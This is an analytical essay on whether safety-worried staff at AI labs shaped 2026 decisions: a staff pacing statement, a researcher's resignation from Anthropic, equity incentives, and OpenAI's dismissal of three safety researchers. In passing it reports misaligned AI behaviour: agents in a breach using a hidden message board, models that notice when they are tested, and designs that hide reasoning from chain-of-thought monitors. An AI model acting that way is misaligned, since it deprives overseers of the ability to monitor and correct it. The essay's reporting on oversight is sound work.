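Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement. A copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*) and later rose to 1,386. Korbak and colleagues counted 394 signatories from OpenAI.

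Andrew Trask compared the first evening's signatures with workforce figures from LinkedIn and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The DeepMind figure is too high because some of the Google signers work elsewhere in the company. OpenAI's share was still more than three times the share of its staff who had signed the open letter on military use by the day after the Pentagon's deadline. Signing was also much safer this time because the company's own research chiefs had signed too. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, almost a quarter, withheld their names.

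More senior capabilities staff signed Pacing the Frontier than any other staff protest over AI risk. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan; Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code. OpenAI's leads for pretraining systems and pretraining data also signed, as did several of its reinforcement learning engineers. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big training improvements were easier to find, and now "kind of" wished they were harder.

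The list doesn't show how many signers are capabilities staff, because many gave no job title or just "member of technical staff", which can cover capabilities or safety work. It also includes recruiters and salespeople. But it does show that frontier labs employ people who build the models and worry about catastrophe, and that some of them are in charge, which the earlier cases left in doubt.

### Whether staff moved their companies

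Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement within about a day. Anthropic noted that its chief executive had signed, and that its research on recursive self-improvement, published in June, pointed to the same need. OpenAI said, more vaguely, that "at some point in the future" AI progress might be so fast that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. On 29 July, Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

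An optimist could see this as staff changing their companies' public positions. Amodei had called stopping or even substantially slowing AI fundamentally untenable in an earlier essay, but by September he wrote that "we must slow the pace". OpenAI took the word "pacing" from Jasmine Wang of its own safety staff. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, best explained how such a statement might work, saying he signed because it helps to establish common knowledge. A worried researcher may suspect that her colleagues are worried too, but after reading the list she knows they are, and knows that they know the same about her. Executives know it too, so they would find it harder to dismiss slowing down as a fringe view.

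A sceptic would reply that leadership gave up nothing by approving the request. The statement bound no employer and set no date, and nobody threatened to resign if leadership ignored it. The Trump administration had argued that international AI governance would hold the United States back against China, so the companies were asking for something they seemed unlikely to get soon. One of Mowshowitz's readers contrasted the statement, which put pressure on the US government, with the OpenAI letter of 2023, and argued that staff letters work when they put pressure on management.

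The companies may even have gained from it. Nolan reported that over the previous two months the government had restricted new models with few rules and little transparency. It had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of another. Executives might well have preferred an orderly international scheme to more of these restrictions. Critics also suspected the big labs of wanting rules that would keep out smaller rivals, although The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* calls this "a charge, not a proven motive".

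The order of events supports the sceptic. Anthropic publicly called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, nearly eight weeks before the statement, so its leaders did not need the signatures to persuade them. Amodei said in September that he had changed his mind because AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer and because the Hugging Face breach had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He did not mention pressure from staff. If OpenAI helped to write the statement, its leaders can hardly have been reluctant either. Employees may have persuaded them privately in the weeks before the statement, but no public account describes this.

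Meta is a useful comparison because its chief executive plainly disagreed. On the day Zhao and dozens of his colleagues signed, Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival labs for a discourse "overwhelmingly filled with doom", and told the New York Times that tightly controlling AI would be "abandoning our values". Meta's signers were a tiny share of its workforce, so this is weak evidence of what a larger group could do. But Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement when their leaders already agreed with it, whereas Zuckerberg did not change his mind even though his chief scientist signed.

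OpenAI also signed a second open letter, dated 24 July, in which Microsoft, Nvidia and others argued against restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. More than 200 companies eventually signed it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copies, so widespread release would make the frontier harder to pace. A company can reasonably hold both views, but it may also sign both letters without having worked out how to reconcile them.

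### Whether a lab can slow down alone

The signers wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. This is a collective-action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Axios compared it to the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example from game theory. Suppose there are two labs, with invented numbers for how good each outcome is for each lab, counting both profit and safety.

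| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Lab A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Lab A does better by racing whether Lab B slows (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). The same is true for Lab B, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing together. A promise doesn't help, since each lab would gain by breaking it. They need an agreement that someone can verify and enforce, which neither can create alone. The problem gets harder with more labs, some of them in China. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if the US labs paced themselves.

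Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said bluntly of the companies, "They could just stop." His complaint has some force because every lab can argue that it can't slow down while the others continue, and each lab's refusal then becomes the next one's excuse. Anthropic relied on this argument in February when it dropped its promise to pause. Someone convinced by it can keep building more capable models indefinitely while sincerely wishing that everyone would stop.

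Sinofsky overstates his case if he means that a lab could stop permanently without losing much, since its customers and researchers would move to rivals, who would still build the models. But the dilemma applies only to measures that hurt a lab more than they help it. Mowshowitz thinks the labs invest so little in alignment that moving resources into it would serve their own interests, and they don't need a treaty to do that. A lab can also usually slow down instead of stopping. Amodei wrote that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. He was discussing agreements between countries, but the same should hold for a company. OpenAI's partial pause in August did not prevent it from releasing its next model.

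A lab that sincerely accepts the argument could also publicly promise to accept a specific limit if named rivals accepted the same one, and say what evidence of their compliance it would need. The promise wouldn't restrict the lab if the rivals refused, and it would show who was blocking a slowdown. The statement's signers could have asked their employers for such a promise. Schulman came closest, writing that he would like labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

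### What had come of it by December 2026

No law or government policy can be traced to the statement. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, endorsed it by name on 4 August (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*) and called for mandatory rules. Ted Lieu, another Democratic congressman, linked it to a proposed bill for an AI kill switch. The FRONTIER Act, a bill on federal oversight of frontier AI, was already before the House by 27 July (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*), so it cannot be credited to the statement. Roll Call reported in mid-September that Congress was far from a consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation (Roll Call, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*). By late November, months of hearings had produced no consensus bill, and committees were fighting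 over which of them should lead (Faisal, 2026, *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*).

State lawmakers took up the idea but asked the labs to act. On 3 September, sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on them to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, with terms that the labs would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. The sponsors' reason, given in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), was that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond. They used the staff statement's phrase "pace the frontier" but did not mention the statement.

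The clearest sign of the statement's influence is what the companies said on 12 September. Amodei linked to the statement in his essay and proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each lab, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and global coordination. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI then matched that pledge. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said pacing had been a primary topic of discussion inside OpenAI in recent weeks (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Within nine hours, the four biggest labs had endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

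The executives probably took their wording from the statement and learned from it that many of their staff would approve. It is less clear that the statement caused the change itself, because the breach had caused widespread alarm and an Anthropic researcher had resigned in public four days earlier. Also, the only firm commitment was to outside evaluators, who could help verify a slowdown but do not slow anything themselves. Altman had told staff that week that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work, possibly together with other labs, but he did not know whether they would all agree (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

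Competition law may make a joint limit harder to reach. Amodei wanted Washington to grant a narrow antitrust waiver so that rivals could discuss safety. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before addressing safety (ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026)). By 21 September, plaintiffs had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development and that paying subscribers could lose out (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)).

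## Anthropic's staff, their shares and Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned because he feared that AI might kill everyone. Four days later, Amodei wrote out of the same fear that the labs must slow down. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so he was capabilities staff by any definition. Most of the people who objected in the earlier disputes were safety researchers or executives, or were worried about something else.

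### Why Coxon left

Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. Of OpenAI and Anthropic, he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would act as responsibly.

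This comparison counts against the claim. If worried staff made a lab hold back, Anthropic should be holding back more than OpenAI, but Coxon thought it was racing too. About three times as large a share of staff signed the July statement on pacing at Anthropic as at OpenAI, which fits his impression of the two workforces. But he had been at Anthropic for only about four months (six weeks, according to some critics), so he can't have known most of his colleagues well.

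In an interview for Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Coxon said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he was afraid of what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said models were getting harder to monitor because they know when someone is testing them and think about it. According to The State of AI, he told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety reputation had attracted him, and that its safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

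Coxon's evidence partly supports the claim. He was a capabilities researcher worried enough to quit, yet he had seen people doing sincere safety work and had seen no corners cut. He objected to the race itself, which is an executive decision. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reports that he thought preventing the race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Only governments could impose that on every lab. There is no public sign that he asked Anthropic's leadership to change anything before he resigned, so we can't tell from his case how they would have answered.

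Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, which requires six months of employment. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He could have waited two months and then said the same things, so giving up the shares is decent evidence that he meant them. He still owns OpenAI equity, which would probably lose value under the ban he suggested.

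### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied the next day that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

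Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted his own thread in a personal capacity. He said researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, a worried engineer at Anthropic would achieve little by persuading leadership that the danger is real, because leadership already thinks so. She would have to persuade them that racing is the wrong response, which is harder to argue and which she may not believe herself.

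Anthropic deserves some credit because its current employees could write all this. Two years earlier, former OpenAI employees had risked losing their shares by saying much less. But Hubinger, Marks and Benton are safety staff, and their agreement about the danger is not evidence that any of them had changed a decision.

The resignation reached far more people than earlier ones. In the blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) puts Coxon's first message at 169 million views by 13 September. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew about 6 million views. About a million people saw Mrinank Sharma's post when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". paddo attributes the wider reach of Coxon's resignation to the colleagues who confirmed his account. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, puts more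 weight on timing, because Americans had turned against data centres during the year. He also warns that a claim can spread through repetition, whether or not it is true.

Both explanations may be right, and they suggest that leaving and staying can complement each other. Coxon was free to attack both companies, and the people who stayed could confirm what he said. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, though he had already been drafting one.

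### What leadership did

In its official response, Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. On 13 September, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", paddo reports. The day before, he had published his essay on pacing and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

Anthropic would probably have made that promise without Coxon, since four days is very little time to prepare an essay, a new policy on access and a round of endorsements from other labs. Anthropic had been calling for a global pause mechanism since June. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post in favour of both voluntary slowing and binding rules. Coxon may still have hurried the announcement or made its tone more urgent.

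Amodei also did not accept Coxon's remedy. Coxon wanted the option of a ban on improving capabilities and thought a private company should not be making such decisions. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and Anthropic continued to set its own pace. paddo concludes that the two men never disagreed about the danger, only about "who gets to hold the wheel". That slightly oversimplifies the disagreement, since the outside evaluators were a real concession, but it is hard to find anything that Anthropic stopped doing because Coxon left.

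### When worry becomes a reason to race

Joe Carlsmith considered much the same facts and joined Anthropic. He had led research on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, and was hired to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave. He explained his reasons unusually frankly, and they would also apply to a capabilities engineer worried about AI risk, though his own job was not capabilities work.

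In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith puts the chance that the AI that frontier labs are building destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing that or playing an important part in it, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence justify the risk at present. In his view, the only viable justification for trying to build it is that someone else will anyway.

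He went for three main reasons. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, because a frontier lab can do things that outsiders can't, such as setting norms for testing, showing the public how models misbehave and lending its credibility to regulation. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He also thinks a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall, as long as their own work pushes in the right direction. And he thought he was especially well suited to the job.

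Carlsmith points out a weakness in his own thought experiment about the industry without Anthropic. It also requires imagining what all the company's staff would be doing instead. Some might be working for governments or nonprofits, where their talent could do more good.

Carlsmith disagrees that Anthropic should stop because it would want every lab to stop. He argues that a lab's own restraint makes sense as part of a common policy only if the others think in a similar way, and he believes that some of them would keep going whatever Anthropic did. One reader replied that the essay read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith should campaign for an international treaty instead.

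Coxon and Carlsmith both think AI is enormously dangerous and that no company should be taking the risk. They disagree about what follows from the belief that rivals would be worse. The more dangerous someone with that belief thinks AI is, the more it seems to matter that the careful lab builds it first.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on staff's opinion of the competition. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15% if Anthropic builds superintelligence first. If it holds back, it has a 30% chance of being first. If it races, it has a 50% chance, but everyone hurries, which adds 2 percentage points to the risk whoever wins. The overall risk then depends on how reckless the rivals are:

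| Risk if a rival is first, before any hurry | Anthropic holds back | Anthropic races |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.5% | 19.5% |
| 30% | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Racing makes everyone less safe in the first row and safer in the second, although Anthropic's own models are equally dangerous in both. An employee who overestimates OpenAI's recklessness will therefore support racing when it does harm, out of sincere concern for safety.

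Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "maybe excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. He had worked at OpenAI, so he could judge the company better than most of his colleagues could, but he had no such advantage on China. People at Anthropic also have a financial reason to think badly of their competitors, since the belief justifies continuing the work that makes their shares valuable.

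Shared concern may well restrain Anthropic in its daily work while making the decision to race easier to defend. One way to tell would be to ask staff in advance what evidence about their rivals would persuade them to slow down. Those who can't name any are probably using the rivals as an excuse. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may at some point have reason enough that it should drop out of the race unilaterally and turn to advocacy or public research. He wishes he were more confident that it would do so, and is wary of any hope that depends on the company accepting crippling commercial losses.

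### Shares and the hiring question

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 with a value of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026). Its roughly 5,300 employees together reportedly held $232 billion of equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, though early employees presumably hold far more than recent recruits.

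Anthropic has tried to hire people who could accept their shares losing their value. Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* describes a culture interview that every candidate goes through. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a vaguer question about safety and revenue, perhaps because interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a fixed script. Two former employees said the question was not part of the process in their time, but posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, suggest that interviewers were asking it in 2025.

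The question is sensible, but candidates can easily work out the right answer. Some pay thousands of dollars for coaching before interviews with AI companies. One person wrote on Blind that they had answered honestly that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer did not seem to like it. If Anthropic rejects people for saying that, it will select some people who would sincerely accept the loss and some who only pretend they would.

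A single unnamed source told Axios that Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. If the report is accurate, he may expect his staff to resist an expensive safety decision. He also has a great deal of money at stake, although he has repeatedly pledged to give away 80% of his wealth.

Going public could weaken or strengthen equity's influence on staff. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. For someone with average holdings, that was more than $4 million, enough to resign on principle without worrying about money. But the other 90% now has a price that changes every day, and staff can see how a cautious announcement affects it. Carlsmith, who joined before the listing, planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or absorb a fall in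 the equity's value. He still recognised a risk that the equity would distort his judgement, a particular concern for people who directly influence safety decisions.

### Whether staff would revolt against a slowdown

Long before the listing, one online commentator predicted that Anthropic's staff would revolt if executives knowingly cut the value of its shares, for example by switching from growing as fast as possible to growing only as fast as safety allowed. The commentator expected a revolt much like the one at OpenAI in 2023, when a lucrative share sale was at stake, and argued that people who care about a mission will usually work for less, so if Anthropic pays about as much as OpenAI for similar talent, its staff can't care very much about safety.

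The commentator also offered the counterargument that Anthropic may be choosing from a smaller pool of people who worry about AI, whose scarcity could raise their pay by about as much as idealism lowers it. Another reply was that mission-driven companies don't usually pay extra for commitment, and that SpaceX gets people to put up with bad working conditions. A simpler problem with the original argument is that Anthropic doesn't negotiate pay, so its salaries show what the company chooses to offer, not the least its staff would accept. Records of how many recruits turned down higher offers elsewhere would be much better evidence.

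Staff reactions to costly decisions also bear on the forecast. Anthropic's staff are not known to have revolted when it lost government contracts by refusing the Pentagon's terms, or when it limited access to Mythos, a model with dangerous hacking abilities. But it isn't clear that either choice cost the company money overall. After the Pentagon dispute, the Claude app went to the top of the US download charts. OpenAI's staff also did not publicly rebel against its partial training pause in August, though the company had a new model on sale within weeks.

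A proper test would need a decision that clearly cost employees money. For example, if Anthropic delayed its next model by six months over an alarming test result and its shares fell by a fifth, an employee with average holdings would lose nearly $9 million on paper. Resignations over the following months would be informative, particularly if employees who had already sold most of their shares were more willing to accept the delay than those who hadn't. An anonymous survey beforehand would also help, since people may not want to admit to a colleague that they would mind such a delay.

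Whether staff revolted would also depend on who ordered the slowdown. In 2023 OpenAI's employees rallied around a dismissed chief executive, and Microsoft offered them all jobs. If Amodei slowed the company himself, there would be no dismissed leader to rally around, and unhappy engineers would probably leave gradually for other labs. If the Long-Term Benefit Trust forced a slowdown on him, the forecast of a revolt would look much more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the documents Anthropic filed for the listing, finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Staff voting in that dispute would be deciding a matter that affects the value of their own shares.

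Anthropic's leadership seems unlikely to run the experiment soon. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its models can improve their successors. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the filing warns models could develop too quickly for adequate safety measures. But Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. People who bought shares based on the filing would have some reason to feel misled if Anthropic then paused for a long time.

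### Handing decisions to AI

Even with no money at stake, Anthropic's staff would not all want the company to make the same decisions. In November 2026, six days after the listing, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees agree humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show a machine is safer than a human driver, insisting on driving yourself is irrational and perhaps unethical.

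The sources are anonymous and the report gives no numbers, so it is unclear how many people hold this view. People outside Anthropic hold it too. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called it "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", and added that not everyone who expects a handover thinks it would be good.

*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He opposed letting AI govern but thought that in many cases it was clearly desirable to let it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that he also accused rival executives of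 repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

The distinction between governing and doing a task is reasonable, but some cases fit both descriptions. Running a hospital's triage system or a power grid's emergency controls, for example, could be described as a task or as a form of authority. According to Mills, Amodei had told the New York Times in February that AI should take over decisions on which lives depend, though he has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

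People who are equally worried about catastrophe can mean different things by "safer". Carlsmith counts the full-scale disempowerment of humanity as a disaster alongside extinction, and when he joined Anthropic he believed he was more worried about misaligned AI than its typical employee. Suppose two engineers must decide when an AI agent needs a person's approval to act. One would drop the requirement once the agent makes fewer mistakes than the people checking it. The other would still keep it, because an unchecked agent could do great harm if its goals were subtly wrong. Both engineers are risk-aware, but each would think the other's choice made the system more dangerous.

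## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

About three weeks after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. They said it had punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outsiders, which was part of their jobs. The dispute bears on whether risk-aware staff make labs' decisions safer, because staff who fear for their jobs are less likely to object. Anthropic is not known to have punished the colleagues who publicly agreed with Coxon.

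### What OpenAI alleged

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said that day that the three had mishandled information "outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). Early reports suggested that some of the information had gone to an outside safety organisation (Tech Times, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026).

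The three researchers published an open letter on 8 October, and OpenAI replied the next morning. According to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) quotes the company calling the matter a "significant breach of trust".

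OpenAI has not said publicly what any of the three did. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to the Hugging Face investigation or to METR, the nonprofit that investigated the breach. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. That wording suggests contact with the group was at least part of the complaint. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

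### What the researchers answered

Because OpenAI gave no details, most of what outsiders know about the specific allegations comes from the people who deny them.

Korbak worked on how well people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, and he was METR's technical contact during the breach investigation. He said OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said the only reason OpenAI gave was the way he had communicated with METR, and that nobody told him what he had said wrong or put anything in writing. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues add that the investigation had no precedent, that the company was still working out its policies, and that he made every effort to follow those in place at the time.

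Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, tested models for misalignment at OpenAI and worked on the breach investigation. He said the company told him on his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Part of his work was to develop commitments across several companies to keep their models open to monitoring, which required talking to those companies. The letter says that he coordinated with directors and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He invited OpenAI to write to the three researchers with any specific concerns, but predicted that it wouldn't because, he said, the stated reason was a pretext.

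Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. She said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. According to Wang, the company had given her access for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it did not. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. She said that when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

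In the letter, the three researchers also respond to two rumours. One was that they had leaked to The Information for a September article about OpenAI's Astra model and whether people could still monitor it. They deny this and say they had no motive, because the article undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. The other rumour was that somebody had shared a board-level memo. They say OpenAI never raised it with them, so they had no chance to respond.

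Both sides have obvious reasons to tell the story their way, but their accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI may have had a clear general policy on sensitive information that was hard to apply to an investigation unlike any it had run before. A company can also enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have annoyed it. Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 led to a similar argument, since he too said colleagues routinely shared documents in the way OpenAI punished.

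OpenAI could resolve much of this by publishing the findings of its investigation with the secrets removed. It may have legal reasons not to, or the details may be what it wants to protect. Until it publishes the findings, outsiders can't tell whether it dismissed the three researchers for carelessness or because they were inconvenient.

### Why colleagues might stop speaking

The researchers' wider argument doesn't depend entirely on their innocence. They wrote that if OpenAI now dismisses people for conduct it considered normal a month earlier, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Wang was blunter on X, saying the message to remaining staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next".

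Suppose a researcher sees something odd in a model's training logs and wants METR's opinion. She would normally remove the confidential details and email METR. Since the October dismissals, though, she thinks there is a 2% chance that she would lose her job for sending the email, along with $2 million in unvested shares. On these invented numbers, her expected loss is $40,000 in shares, and the oddity will probably turn out to be nothing, so she may well let it go. Whether OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals makes no difference to her if she doesn't know what those grounds were.

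OpenAI could fairly answer that she should ask her manager before sending anything, since a lab that lets evaluators see unreleased models has to trust its staff to keep secrets. But asking a manager works only if the manager understands why what she noticed matters. Before the Hugging Face breach, one of OpenAI's teams had noticed agents using a hidden message board, and the information never reached the people who needed it.

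It is not known how many people have stopped speaking up. The letter, written by people who had already left, says that former colleagues are afraid but names none of them. Current employees have not publicly confirmed this, but that would be expected whether or not they were afraid.

Staff may also have felt less free to speak even before the dismissals. The letter describes open disagreement as an integral part of working at OpenAI until the week of the dismissals. But Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was already a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. The culture may have recovered after he left, or the letter's writers may have described it generously to appeal to the company's better side.

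OpenAI could fairly easily collect good evidence. It could count how often staff contacted outside evaluators or filed internal safety concerns in the three months before the dismissals and the three months after. An anonymous survey would also help, provided employees believed it was anonymous.

### What the three asked for

Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed the letter to three bodies with oversight of safety at OpenAI: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They did not ask for their jobs back. They made three requests:

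- OpenAI should keep Altman's promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company, and should not use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or narrow what auditors can see.
- It should preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models. As long as companies rely on this ability for safety, neither OpenAI nor its rivals should go ahead with developments that reduce it further.
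- It should publicly reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations.

The request about monitoring would restrict OpenAI the most. A model's chain of thought helps overseers only while the model does its important thinking in readable text. A new design might let it do more of that thinking in internal calculations that nobody can read, and might also make it cheaper or more capable. OpenAI would then have to give up an advantage that a rival could take, so Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree on limits. Korbak had been looking into why monitoring had become harder in Astra-class models. The letter quotes Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as calling this kind of monitoring "fragile" and saying he wants to prevent a race towards designs that nobody can monitor. He and the researchers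 therefore agreed on the problem, at least in public.

Clear rules would do much less harm, and they would also help OpenAI. If the company wrote down what employees may tell METR and who must approve any other disclosure, it could dismiss someone for breaking the rules without frightening everyone else.

### What OpenAI and its staff did next

OpenAI quickly said it accepted the requests. In a 7 October internal memo that the company later gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI also said publicly that it still intended to bring in outside evaluators.

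OpenAI did bring in outside groups. The four it named in November included METR, so the fear that the dismissals would end that relationship has not come true. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also reached a preliminary agreement with METR for another test of its internal monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot agreed with Transluce, another of the four, whose staff work on site and check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (a model earning reward by cheating). Mowshowitz welcomed these steps because OpenAI took them voluntarily, but thought they fell short of the access Altman had promised.

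The new programme also gives staff some of the clarity requested in the letter, though perhaps not in the form its writers wanted. Employees now know that they need OpenAI's approval or involvement to talk to Apollo, so they can't do so without the company knowing. OpenAI told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to more people. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something that Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

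OpenAI's agreement on monitoring is harder to test. Staff will learn how firmly OpenAI holds to it when the company has to choose between a more capable design and a more readable one.

None of the three oversight bodies is known to have replied publicly by early December 2026. They may have questioned executives in private, and the letter may have given more influence to people inside OpenAI who wanted METR to stay. But OpenAI had already promised in September to embed evaluators, so the letter probably did not cause the programme.

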